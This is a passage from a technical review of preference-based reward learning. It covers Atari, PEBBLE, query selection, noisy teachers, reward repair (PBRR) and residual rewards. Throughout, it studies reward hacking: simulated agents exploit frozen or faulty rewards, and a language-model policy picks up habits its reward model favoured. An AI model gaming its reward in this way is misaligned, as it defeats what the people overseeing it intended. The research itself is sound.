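The contractors' labelling mistakes explain little of this. They mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, and when the team added mistakes at that rate to simulated labels, performance dropped much only in Montezuma's Revenge. The larger problem was that the contractors' preferences differed from the game's scoring. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which don't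 reduce the game score, and the agent became passive.

The Pong result makes it more plausible that a bonus for hitting the ball contributed to the endless rallies seen in 2017, although those came from simulated labels. Extra labels improved human-trained Pong considerably. But each setting had only one run with human labels to plot against the true score, so the differences between games are rough estimates.

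### Freezing a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original online training in any game, even though it never trained on the reward model's bad early versions. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed.

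This failure differs from the one in the 2017 ablation, where every label was for random play. The frozen reward models had learned from 6,800 labels collected throughout a successful run, including its best play, and a new agent could still exploit them.

The paper attributes part of the problem to timing. Learned and true reward agreed better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so the reward model often got the total roughly right but not the exact timing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that picking up a key is worth 100 points and the reward model spreads them evenly over the ten steps before the pick-up. An agent that walks straight to the key correctly receives 100 points, but one that paces just short of it for 1,000 steps receives 10,000 without ever picking it up.

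The same example shows why the usual check can miss the problem. The team compared the learned reward with the true reward on play by the agent that had trained alongside the reward model, and that agent walks straight to the key. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reprints the plots of this comparison and counts Hero among the games where the learned reward fits well, although the frozen reward failed in Hero and two other games.

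During online training, the clips sent for labeling would soon show the pacing, and new labels would lower its reward. Ibarz and colleagues saw the true score drop for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but they found lasting reward hacking only when the reward was frozen. They conclude that online feedback is effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari.

That is reasonable for these games, but the frozen runs both stopped the labels and introduced a new agent. Continuing to train the original agent on the frozen reward would have shown how much each change mattered, as would giving a new agent the old reward model and continuing to update it with labels.

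### Better training, worse reward

The Atari paper covers the frozen-reward test in half a page, while *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about it. In the 2023 paper, the "sampler" is the agent that trains alongside the reward model and supplies the clips, and the "relearner" is a new agent that later trains on the frozen reward.

Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forward. Every reward model got 2,000 simulated comparisons in 50 rounds. Only the sampler's training time between rounds varied, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each total, the team trained ten reward models and then five relearners on each.

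With more training, the samplers improved but the relearners got worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained sampler runs fast in nearly every clip, so the labels mostly distinguish fast from slightly faster running and give little information about how to get from flailing, where a relearner starts, to running. The explanation fits the clips they inspected, where the 1-million-step run covered slow and fast movement and the 8-million-step run was mostly fast, but they did not test this hypothesis by adding slow clips back. If it is right, discarding old labels, as the 2017 Atari system did, makes the learned reward less useful for training a new agent, and the original agent's performance would not show the problem.

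The pattern did not appear in a small grid world with one goal. Training the sampler for longer did not harm the relearners there, even though, by one measure, the learned reward drifted away from the true one.

A second grid world had two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, with reward for staying in the inner room. Samplers settled there, so few clips showed the outer room, and single reward models sometimes gave high scores to places in it. Some relearners pursued those scores and earned almost no true reward, while about as many did much better than their samplers. When the team averaged five reward models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed the same with one reward model or five, so the improvement was visible only in the relearners.

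Averaging worked here because different models gave falsely high scores in different places. Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model in Atari, and it is still unknown whether an ensemble would have prevented the failures in their runs with a frozen reward model. HalfCheetah's true reward is close to a simple linear formula, so these failures can also happen in uncomplicated tasks.

### A correct reward, or one correct along a single path?

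Online labels correct the reward mainly in states the agent that supplied the clips visited often, and a new agent may visit different states from its first step. McKinney and colleagues therefore argue that a method whose reward can't train a new agent has not really learned a reward function, and has at most learned a policy with the reward model's help.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) supports this with theory, showing that a reward model can have a low error on its training distribution and still lead to a policy that falls far short of the best one.

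This matters a great deal to anyone who plans to reuse the learned reward with a stronger algorithm, a larger network or a new environment, but little to a developer who wants one agent for one environment and can discard the reward model afterwards. A high score by the original agent is weak evidence that the reward can be reused, and training a few new agents on it from scratch is a far better test.

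Some learned rewards still work when they are frozen and used to train a new policy. In the Atari study, six of the nine games showed no comparable collapse. New policies also did well on most of the rewards in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), though one got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that restarting a language model from its original state in every round was a robust choice, which suggests that the updated reward models did not work only for the policies that had supplied their data. However, each restarted policy in that study was already competent and was kept near its starting point by a small KL penalty, whereas a robot that starts out flailing has to change its behavior much more.

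Asking for feedback on behaviour that no agent has yet produced can make a reward less dependent on the agent's path. Reddy and colleagues report that reward models trained on hypothetical behaviour transferred well to new environments. Their method needs a model that predicts what the environment will do next, which is hard to learn for complex visual tasks.

Labelling exploits afterwards may not be enough. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model to write a counsellor's replies and collected the bad habits that its reward model had encouraged, such as stacking several questions in one reply. They built about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred reply avoided these habits and the other did not, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model. When they trained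 a policy on the new reward model, its predicted reward again rose while its score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell, and most of its bad habits were new. A program had chosen the preferred replies partly by the old reward model's scores, so some of the old errors may have carried over. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on test comparisons, at 78.5% and 78.6%.

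## Robot control: reusing old experience and choosing which behaviour to label

For their simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used an on-policy algorithm, which learns from the current policy's latest experience and then discards it. A changing reward does little harm to such an algorithm because its data contain no old rewards, but the agent needs a lot of practice. Off-policy algorithms store the agent's past steps, along with the reward received at each step, in a replay buffer and learn from them many times. If people keep correcting the reward model, the stored rewards go out of date with every correction, and the agent learns from a mixture of old and new rewards.

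*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) runs the reward model over the entire buffer of stored experience whenever the model changes, and overwrites every reward. Suppose an early model gives a walking robot a reward of 0.8 for each step on which it leans far forward, and new human labels bring this down to 0.1. Without relabelling, the robot would keep learning to lean from thousands of stored steps. Relabelling corrects all of their rewards at once, without new practice or more human labels.

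The full procedure is:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps with no task reward.
2. The system picks a batch of clip pairs from the stored behaviour, and a teacher labels them.
3. An ensemble of three reward models trains on all the labels so far.
4. The system recalculates every reward in the buffer.
5. The agent continues to act, and trains on random samples from the buffer using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm. On the walking and running tasks, the system asks for the next batch of labels after 20,000 steps.

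### Exploring before the first question

A robot with a randomly initialised policy mostly twitches, and a person can say little of use about two clips of twitching. Ibarz and colleagues had solved this problem with demonstrations, which are often expensive. Lee and colleagues instead had the agent explore first, using a reward for novelty:

r(s) = log ‖s − sₖ‖

Here s is the robot's current state, such as its joint positions and speeds, and sₖ is the k-th closest state in the buffer. The reward is high when even the k-th closest state is far away, so the agent explores states it has rarely visited. The first clips then show more varied and coherent movement, and more of the pairs differ in ways a person can judge. However, the novelty reward does not depend on the task, so the agent may never reach the behaviour people want.

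### What PEBBLE achieved

In most of the experiments, a scripted teacher that made no mistakes provided the labels. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on three simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: walking on two legs, walking on four, and running as a simplified cheetah. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, but even with 2,100 labels it did not match PPO trained on the true reward. On the four-legged robot, relabelling improved performance considerably and exploration improved it further. Exploration also helped the PPO version on both walking tasks, so part of the gain does not depend on reusing experience.

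Moving objects with a robot arm took many more labels. PEBBLE matched SAC on six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark for simulated arms, with label budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 on four tasks and 25,000 or 50,000 on the other two. At the 3 to 5 seconds per comparison measured in 2017, 50,000 labels would take a person 42 to 69 hours.

Lee and colleagues acted as the human teachers themselves, for at most an hour per task. With 50 labels they taught a cart to swing a pole and a hopping robot to do a backflip, and with 200 they taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. The 2017 backflip had taken 900 labels. In another test, an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg, whereas an agent trained with 200 human labels walked on both. These human results are much weaker evidence of how many labels are needed than the results from scripted teachers,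 because the paper shows the behaviours in videos and still frames, without success rates, and the teachers knew the system well.

### Three ways to choose a pair

The ideal query would be the one whose answer most improves the final policy. Finding it would mean working out what the agent would learn from every possible answer, which is far too much computation. Lee and colleagues compared three substitutes:

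- **Uniform selection** picks pairs at random.
- **Disagreement-based selection**, the 2017 rule, keeps the pairs on which the reward models disagree most.
- **Entropy-based selection** keeps the pairs whose outcome the reward model finds hardest to predict. If P is the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B, the rule picks pairs with a high value of −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P), which peaks at P = ½.

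The last two rules can choose different pairs. If three reward models predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, their disagreement is large. If all three predict 0.5, perhaps because the pair is a tie, they don't disagree at all, but the entropy is at its maximum.

Both uncertainty-based rules beat random selection on the four-legged robot, but neither helped on the simpler walking and running tasks. They generally did better on the harder Meta-World tasks and made little difference on the easier ones. *B-Pref* confirmed the advantage on the four-legged robot, and found that the uncertainty-based rules produced better agents even though the teacher judged more of their pairs to be ties. A tie on an uncertain pair is still informative because it trains the reward model to give the two clips equal total reward. Rules that chose pairs to cover the widest range of behaviour did no better than random selection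 and took longer to run.

### Questions about behaviour the agent has abandoned

Carefully chosen queries often help little. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that this is because many of them concern behaviour the agent no longer shows. The answers may make the reward model more accurate overall, but they give the current policy little guidance. The problem arises when a system draws its queries from a large store of old experience. On-policy systems avoid it because their clips come from recent behaviour.

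Hu and colleagues first showed the problem using only eight labels, with an agent that had to cross a square to reach a goal. Random and disagreement-based selection both tended to pick clips from outside the current policy's usual path. In larger tasks, Hu and colleagues found that the current policy was unlikely to produce the clips that PEBBLE chose.

Their remedy is to choose pairs at random from the agent's latest episodes, usually the last ten. Their PEBBLE baseline chose from the last 100. In the walking task, an episode lasts about 1,000 steps and labelling sessions are 20,000 steps apart. The last ten episodes therefore all come after the previous session, while the last 100 go back about five sessions.

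A short proof supports the idea. If the learned reward is off by at most ε on average over the states and actions the current policy visits, and the agent's estimate of future reward adds an error of at most α, the total error in the policy's estimated value is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

where γ is the discount. With γ = 0.99, as in these experiments, the first term is 100ε, so accuracy on current behaviour matters a lot. But the result covers only the value of the current policy. It gives no assurance that the reward model will recognise a better policy that behaves differently.

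The complete method, QPA, also takes half of the agent's training samples from recent episodes and cuts each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips that keep the original label. The table shows average scores and standard deviations over five runs. SURF is a variant of PEBBLE that adds pairs the reward model labels itself when it is confident.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC on true reward |
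|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 | 949 |
| Walker-walk | 150 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 | 862 ± 128 | 949 |
| Cheetah-run | 60 | 301 ± 144 | 379 ± 256 | 529 ± 59 | 812 |
| Cheetah-run | 140 | 499 ± 204 | 591 ± 62 | 648 ± 65 | 812 |
| Quadruped-run | 600 | 167 ± 149 | 342 ± 103 | 404 ± 100 | 660 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 |
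| Humanoid-stand | 5,000 | 28 ± 44 | 45 ± 78 | 79 ± 89 | 503 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |

On Walker-walk and Cheetah-run, QPA with 60 labels scored higher on average than PEBBLE with more than twice as many. On Quadruped-run, it scored about the same with 600 labels as PEBBLE did with 1,000. On Humanoid-stand, every method failed with 5,000 labels, so choosing better queries did not make up for having half the labels. The gains on the robot arm were small compared with the variation between runs. For example, QPA unlocked a door in 80% of trials and PEBBLE in 74%, with standard deviations of about 38 percentage points.

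These figures do not isolate the effect of asking about recent behaviour. SURF still uses disagreement-based queries, yet it closed most of the gap between PEBBLE and QPA on Walker-walk. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested PEBBLE with only its query rule changed, and scores improved considerably across two walker tasks and Cheetah-run. That is the best evidence for their explanation, though all three tasks are fairly easy.

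They also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer, in case older clips were useful, but performance fell. This result probably depends on the kind of task. A running robot's reward rises gradually with its speed, so even the latest clips nearly always include some slightly better than others. But in Pong, an old clip of a scored point could be more useful than any number of new clips from a rally in which nobody scores.

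In the main experiments, labelling stopped partway through training. On the four-legged robot, QPA at first learned faster than SAC trained on the true reward, then stopped improving once the labels ended. With more labels spread over all of training, QPA often learned faster than SAC and ended with a higher score on Quadruped-run. Because the number of labels and the length of the labelling period changed together, the comparison does not separate their effects.

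Concentrating labels on recent behaviour may also have a drawback. Hu and colleagues deliberately give up accuracy across all behaviour to gain accuracy near the current policy, so their reward models may work badly for training new agents, as some of McKinney and colleagues' models did.

In a small test with human labels, two people supplied 100 preferences for Cheetah-run, and QPA again learned more from them than PEBBLE did. The human labels also corrected an error by the scripted teacher, which preferred a robot sliding along on its back to one standing still because the benchmark rewards only forward speed. People would not normally choose the sliding robot, and the agent trained on human labels moved more naturally.

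### Starting with bad behaviour

People's first labels often teach the reward model only that clumsy movement is bad. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose teaching it this before collecting any labels. Their method, SDP, collects 50,000 steps from a random policy, assigns each step the lowest reward the task allows (0 in the DeepMind Control tasks), and trains the reward model to predict these values.

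The random steps then go into the agent's replay buffer, and the agent acts and trains for a while before the first human query. Queries draw only on this newer behaviour, so people don't spend time judging the random data again. In an ablation on Walker-walk, using both the pre-trained reward model and the early agent training worked better than using either alone.

Many of the automatic zero labels are slightly wrong. In the random Walker-walk data, the true reward per step reached 0.29. The maximum was lower in most tasks, and in Cheetah-run it never exceeded 0.007. Human feedback can correct these errors because the zeros only give the reward model its starting point. The model then trains on people's comparisons, and the usual loss does not penalise it for departing from its earlier predictions. When SDP runs with PEBBLE, relabelling should also overwrite the zeros in the buffer. But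 a useful movement wrongly scored as worthless may keep that score if the agent never repeats it.

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four preference-learning methods, including PEBBLE and SURF, on nine simulated tasks. It significantly improved either the final score or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and never made either significantly worse. The versions without SDP also had access to the random data, so the benefit came from how SDP used it. Because each combination could succeed on either of two measures, chance could explain a few of the 23 improvements, but not most.

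The experiments gave both versions the same number of labels, so they show better results from the same amount of feedback but don't measure how many labels were saved. In the most striking result, 60 labels were enough to come close to SAC's final performance with the true reward. However, those labels were exact numerical ratings from a simulated teacher, and each one contains far more information than a choice between two clips.

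The study with people is more useful. Sixteen participants labelled clips from one or both of two simple balancing tasks, giving 40 or 48 preferences per run. In both tasks, SDP significantly beat PEBBLE on final score or learning speed. Twelve participants had a background in AI, and the instructions explained which kinds of movement were better, so the study does not show how people would do without guidance. It is still stronger than most evidence in this area. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies and found that fewer than half tested their methods on people other than the authors.

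Random data is easy to collect in simulation, but collecting it on a physical robot requires 50,000 steps of uncontrolled movement. *UBP2* (2026) proposes a method that starts with no collected experience, pretrained reward model or pretrained model of the environment, and uses uncertainty to guide exploration. This is a harder test of how much a system can learn from its labels alone, although the agent still has to practise once training begins.

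### Teachers who make mistakes

A scripted teacher that never makes a mistake can make a method look cheaper than it would be with people. *B-Pref* therefore changes one part of the teacher's behaviour at a time, using this version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = exp(β Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ r_A,t) / [exp(β Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ r_A,t) + exp(β Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ r_B,t)]

The sums run over the H steps of each clip, and r_A,t is the true reward at step t of clip A. The number β sets how reliably the teacher chooses the better clip. A very large β gives a perfect teacher, and β = 0 gives random answers. One teacher uses β = 1 and makes most of its errors on pairs of clips that are close in value. Another starts with the correct answer each time but has a 10% chance of reversing it.

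The short-sighted teacher uses a γ of 0.9, so recent steps count more. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. Two other teachers give no wrong answers but sometimes decline to choose. One skips a pair if neither clip earns at least a tenth of what the current policy averages over a clip of that length. The other calls a tie if the difference between the clips is smaller than that amount. Both thresholds rise as the agent improves, so a pair that these teachers would have judged early in training may later be skipped or called a tie.

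Skipping comparisons and calling ties did little harm, and on the four-legged robot they sometimes led to better results than always picking a winner. Wrong answers often hurt performance badly, both in PEBBLE and in the PPO version of the 2017 system. *B-Pref* draws no separate conclusion about short-sighted teachers. It reports most of these results as graphs, so it is hard to tell how many extra labels a given error rate would require.

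Selecting uncertain pairs and relabelling old experience both save labels, but they could make the teacher's errors more damaging. Uncertainty-based selection picks pairs that are hard to predict, and the teacher with β = 1 makes most of its mistakes on pairs close in value. Relabelling then applies any resulting error in the reward model to the whole replay buffer. *B-Pref* did not test either effect separately, but together they give good reason to distrust label counts measured with a perfect teacher.

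The 2017 assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time offered little protection against wrong labels. *B-Pref* tried the same adjustment with 500 labels on Walker-walk and a teacher that reversed 10% of its answers, and the improvement was marginal. The adjustment doesn't identify which labels are wrong, so *RIME* (2024) instead filters out suspect labels during training. Filtering individual answers is less suited to a teacher who consistently prefers the wrong behaviour. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies this problem by adding four simulated experts with different reliability to PEBBLE's training loop.

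Letting people decline to choose between clips looks like the easier improvement. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues that makes fuller use of ties by training the reward model to give tied clips similar rewards.

Other researchers avoid the cost of human labels by having a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, judge the agent's behaviour. In the pairwise methods that *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses as baselines on Meta-World, the model compares two single frames picked at random from the agent's experience. Each label takes one call to the model, or two if it first writes an analysis of the frames, so collecting tens of thousands of labels is practical. However, a single frame doesn't show how the robot arm reached its position.

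## Repairing a hand-written reward with a few comparisons

The Atari and robot systems used labels to teach the reward model everything about a task, including things that a designer could have written down. Many engineers instead write a reward formula, train an agent on it, see the agent do something absurd, and edit the formula. For example, an engineer who rewards a fleet of self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic may find them blocking a motorway on-ramp, because traffic on the motorway moves fastest when no other cars can join it.

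*Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) automated this editing with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). PBRR keeps the designer's formula and uses comparisons only to learn what to add to or subtract from it. Because the proxy reward is hand-written rather than learned from data, its errors come from what the designer forgot or misjudged.

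### A fixed formula plus a learned correction

When action a takes the agent from situation s to situation s′, the repaired reward is

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

The designer's formula r_proxy never changes. The correction g is a neural network and starts at zero. Any true reward can take this form, so the formula rules nothing out, but the method saves labels only if g is much simpler than the whole reward. Each round has four steps:

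1. PPO trains a policy on the current sum.
2. The system records k complete runs, or trajectories, of this policy and k of a fixed reference policy.
3. A judge compares every trajectory of the new policy with every trajectory of the reference policy, which makes k² labels.
4. The system resets g and refits it to all the labels so far.

The reference policy might be an old controller or a rule of thumb. PBRR uses it only for comparison, whereas a KL penalty would keep the new policy close to it.

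### Lowering the bad behaviour instead of raising the good

When the formula ranks a pair wrongly, g can fix the ranking by raising the preferred trajectory or by lowering the rejected one. The usual loss doesn't distinguish between them, because only the difference matters. PBRR adds two penalties that do. Call the pairs that the original formula ranks as the judge did D⁺, and all other pairs D⁻. The loss is

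L(g) = L_pref + λ · mean over D⁺ of [ g(A)² + g(B)² ] + λ · mean over D⁻ of g(W)²

where g(A) is the total correction along trajectory A, and W is the trajectory that the judge preferred.

- L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss, applied to r_proxy + g, and makes the repaired reward fit the judge's choices.
- The D⁺ penalty keeps g near zero on both trajectories of a pair that the formula already ranks correctly.
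- The D⁻ penalty keeps g near zero on the preferred trajectory of a misranked pair. Lowering the rejected trajectory costs nothing extra, so the fit does that.

Suppose the self-driving cars block the on-ramp in trajectory A and drive normally in trajectory B, which comes from the reference policy. In trajectory C, which nobody has compared with anything, they let others merge smoothly. The formula gives totals of 10 for A, 4 for B and 8 for C (these numbers are invented). The judge prefers B to A. Let λ = 1, and assume that C shares no steps with A or B. The table shows three corrections that fit the judge's label equally well.

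| Correction | A, blocking | B, ordinary | C, merging | L_pref | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Raise B by 7 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 0.31 | 49 |
| Raise B and lower A, by 3.5 each | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 0.31 | 12.25 |
| Lower A by 7 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 0.31 | 0 |

If g raises B, the next policy copies the reference policy. If g lowers A, the next policy tries C, which the formula already rated highly, so one label is enough to get from blocking the ramp to letting people merge.

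In the next round the judge prefers C to B. The formula already ranks that pair correctly, so the D⁺ penalty discourages further changes. But the method can get stuck here. If a fourth way of driving is truly better than C but the formula gives it only 7, no policy will try it, so no label will raise its score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example of this failure, which is a familiar problem with undervalued behaviour.

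They expect hand-written rewards to be either right or too generous, as they are in most entries on a 2020 DeepMind list of reward-hacking cases. To allow for formulas that are too harsh, they set λ to 10 divided by the number of pairs in D⁺. Both penalties weaken as these pairs accumulate, so later labels can override them.

### Four formulas with known faults

The team tested PBRR on four simulated tasks from an existing reward-hacking benchmark. Each task comes with a faulty reward formula and a true reward. The team used the true reward to simulate the labels and measure the results.

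| Task | Fault in the formula | What the agent did | Reference policy | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting COVID-19 lockdown levels | Left out the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict lockdowns even when few people were infected | Imitates real government strategies | 6,241 |
| Dosing insulin for type 1 diabetes | Put the cost of treatment ahead of health | Saved money and harmed the patient | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
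| Merging self-driving cars onto a motorway | Rewarded average speed instead of short journeys | Blocked the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Counted tomatoes as watered when the agent stood at a sprinkler | Went to the sprinkler and stayed there | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

These numbers are "few" only relative to the alternatives. But the labels overlap heavily, because the 6,241 comparisons in a lockdown round involve only 158 trajectories. A consistent judge could rank those with about 1,000 comparisons.

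Each comparison is also far harder to judge here than in Atari. The judge sees two complete lockdown policies of 192 steps each, or two stretches of up to 1,920 insulin decisions, instead of two clips lasting a second or two. The team simulated the labels because they thought that getting so many from experts would cost too much.

### Results against five alternatives

PBRR competed with five other methods:

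- PPO on the unrepaired formula, with a penalty for straying from the situations that the reference policy visits. It uses no labels. The team chose the best kind and size of penalty by checking the true reward, an advantage that PBRR did not get.
- A version of the 2017 system, which learns the whole reward from scratch and asks about pairs on which five reward models disagree. The team also gave it trajectories from the reference policy.
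- The same learning from scratch, but with the penalty for straying and with comparisons between the current and reference policies.
- Residual reward modelling, which Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Residual Reward Models*. It also adds a learned correction to a fixed reward, but it fits the correction with the usual loss and asks about trajectories from its own policy.
- Residual reward modelling with the penalty for straying and comparisons against the reference policy.

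After two updates of the reward, PBRR did substantially better than every alternative on three of the four tasks, but on the merging task it only matched the version of the 2017 system. Two updates took 722 labels on the merging and tomato tasks, 3,042 on insulin and 12,482 on lockdowns. By the end, PBRR matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, and it always outperformed its reference policy.

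The main curves average only three runs. The team later ran the five label-using methods six more times each, though for fewer rounds on every task except the tomato one. On three tasks, PBRR was significantly better than each competitor in at least one round. This test is lenient because each extra round gives PBRR another chance to pass. More reassuringly, no competitor was significantly better than PBRR on any task after labelling began.

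The alternatives were also erratic. Their policies often got worse after new labels, so an engineer without access to the true reward wouldn't know which round's policy to keep. On the tomato task, the true reward counts only the first visit to a tomato square. The version of the 2017 system had 1,800 labels showing that visiting more tomato squares was better, but it learned to reward every entry into a tomato square, so its agent kept returning to one tomato.

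Adding PEBBLE's exploration phase to this baseline closed the gap in early performance only on the merging task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that broad exploration yields little useful information when most of the agent's possible behaviors are bad. For example, most untried insulin schedules make the patient ill, and comparing two of them does little to help identify a good one.

### Both parts of the method matter

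The team removed one part of PBRR at a time to find the source of its advantage. Keeping PBRR's comparisons but using the usual loss made results worse and less stable on all four tasks. In the tomato world, the labels mostly favoured the reference policy's trajectories, so the correction raised the reward for the few tomatoes that policy waters. The new policy then went to the same tomatoes and ignored the rest, as in the "raise B" row of the invented example.

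Giving the residual methods the three-term loss was also not enough, except on the merging task, because of how they chose comparisons. On the way to the sprinkler, the agent passes three tomatoes, and the judge prefers trajectories that reach more of them. The correction therefore raised the reward around those three squares. This led the next policy to the same corner, and the tomatoes in the top half of the grid never appeared in a comparison.

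Removing either penalty alone hurt performance only on the lockdown and insulin tasks. The D⁺ penalty mattered more for lockdowns and the D⁻ penalty more for insulin. The team also tried using half of each round's labels on pairs from the current policy alone, as most earlier systems did. Early results were worse on the tomato and lockdown tasks, though the lockdown results were eventually better. Performance on the insulin task declined in later rounds.

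A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the realistic ones. This is surprising, and it is useful because a random policy is always available. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the reference policy's behaviour needs to be different but not necessarily good.

### How wrong can the formula be?

The assumption that designers are too generous mattered less than one might expect. The insulin formula breaks it by penalising good care for being expensive. When the team changed the tomato formula to punish visits to three of the tomatoes, PBRR still came close to the best possible result, but needed more labels. When they removed the reward for speed from an otherwise correct traffic formula, one round of 361 labels repaired it. They also count as pessimistic a lockdown formula whose penalty for critical cases is 20 times too weak, but by their own definition a penalty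 that is too weak makes the reward too generous, so that case tests little.

The formula must contain some information. When a random neural network replaced it, PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance even in the tomato world, and the team recommends learning from scratch in that situation.

The simulated judge chose between trajectories with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on their total true rewards, so it made most of its mistakes on close pairs. When two totals differ by 10, it makes a mistake about once in 22,000 comparisons. The contractors who labelled Atari clips made mistakes far more often. The tomato-world experiments also tested a noisier judge that treated every difference as half its true size, which would reduce its accuracy on a given pair from 90% to 75%, for example. Performance fell with this judge, but not with one only slightly noisier than the original.

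New policies trained on the repaired rewards did well, and much longer training hurt performance only in insulin dosing. The repaired insulin reward evidently still had errors that the shorter training runs had not reached. The team advises training a new policy for only as many steps as the repair used. This is a sensible precaution, but it limits how long the reward can safely be used for training, and users have to keep track of that limit.

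### What the proofs cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of result, and neither fully describes their experiments.

One is a regret bound, a limit on how much true reward the method loses over all its rounds compared with the best policy. The loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, as in an earlier method. The proof requires the true reward to be linear in known features of a trajectory. It also requires the algorithm to switch to a fallback when comparing the current policy with the reference policy would give too little information. The fallback considers all the policies that might still be best and compares the two whose difference is most uncertain. Nobody knows how to find that pair for large neural networks, so the team switched the fallback off in the four main tasks.

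They did run the version with the fallback in three tiny random environments, each with six situations and 729 possible policies. Regret grew more slowly than the square root, as the theorem predicts. For this test, they shrank the theorem's margin of uncertainty because the original was too wide to rule out any policy. They also fitted the correction with the usual loss alone.

The other result concerns the version without the fallback. If the policy comes out the same in two successive rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. The proof assumes that the judge never errs and prefers the trajectory with less regret, which for a single trajectory is

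Σ γᵗ [ V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here V\* is the most reward an agent can expect from a situation, and Q\* is the most it can expect after taking a particular action there. The sum is zero if every action was the best available.

When the policy repeats, the judge has already compared its trajectories with those of the reference policy, and by assumption the repaired reward agrees with every answer. The policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so its trajectories have zero regret under that reward and no reference trajectory can rank above them. The judge ranks trajectories by true regret, so no reference trajectory has less true regret either, and the policy's average result is at least as good as the reference policy's.

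This guarantee does not cover the paper's experiments, although the paper describes them as covered. Their settings match its assumptions, but their labels came from a noisy simulated judge that compared total reward instead of regret. The proof also requires labels on every pair of trajectories the two policies could produce, and it does not show that the policy will ever converge. With a random reference policy, the guarantee would only be that the result is no worse than random behaviour.

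### Why residual rewards worked on robots

Residual reward modelling did badly in these tests but well in its own. Cao and colleagues wanted to save labels on robot tasks, where a rough reward is easy to write. Their reward is

r̂(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

The starting reward r₀ stays fixed, and the correction r′ takes the value of r₀ as an input. Each correction is limited to between −1 and 1, so r₀ has to be on a similar scale. The rest of the method follows PEBBLE, without the exploration phase.

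The experiments used three sources for r₀. The first was a simple formula, such as the negative sum of the distance from the robot's hand to the object and the distance from the object to its goal. The second was code written by GPT-5, a language model. Its reward for the walking task adds speed, upright posture and height, so a robot that stands still at the right height gets half the maximum. The true reward multiplies posture by speed and gives that robot only a sixth of the maximum. The third was a reward learned from 50 demonstrations. Fine-tuning that learned reward on preferences stalled at 20% success in pressing a button, whereas keeping it fixed and adding a correction reached 100%.

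All three versions learned faster than PEBBLE on most tasks, and the advantage grew when labels were scarce. The usual schedule for the robot arm was 50 labels every 5,000 steps, for a total of 5,000 labels. With 5 labels at a time and 500 in total, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the versions with a simple formula or GPT-5's code stayed at 85% or more. A good starting reward also made wrong labels less damaging. The table shows success on the button-pressing task when the teacher makes mistakes. The baseline is MRN, another preference-learning method, and Cao and colleagues added their correction to it.

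| Starting reward | 10% wrong labels | 15% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (MRN) | 16% | 2% |
| Simple formula | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5's code | 91% | 49% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 47% | 29% |

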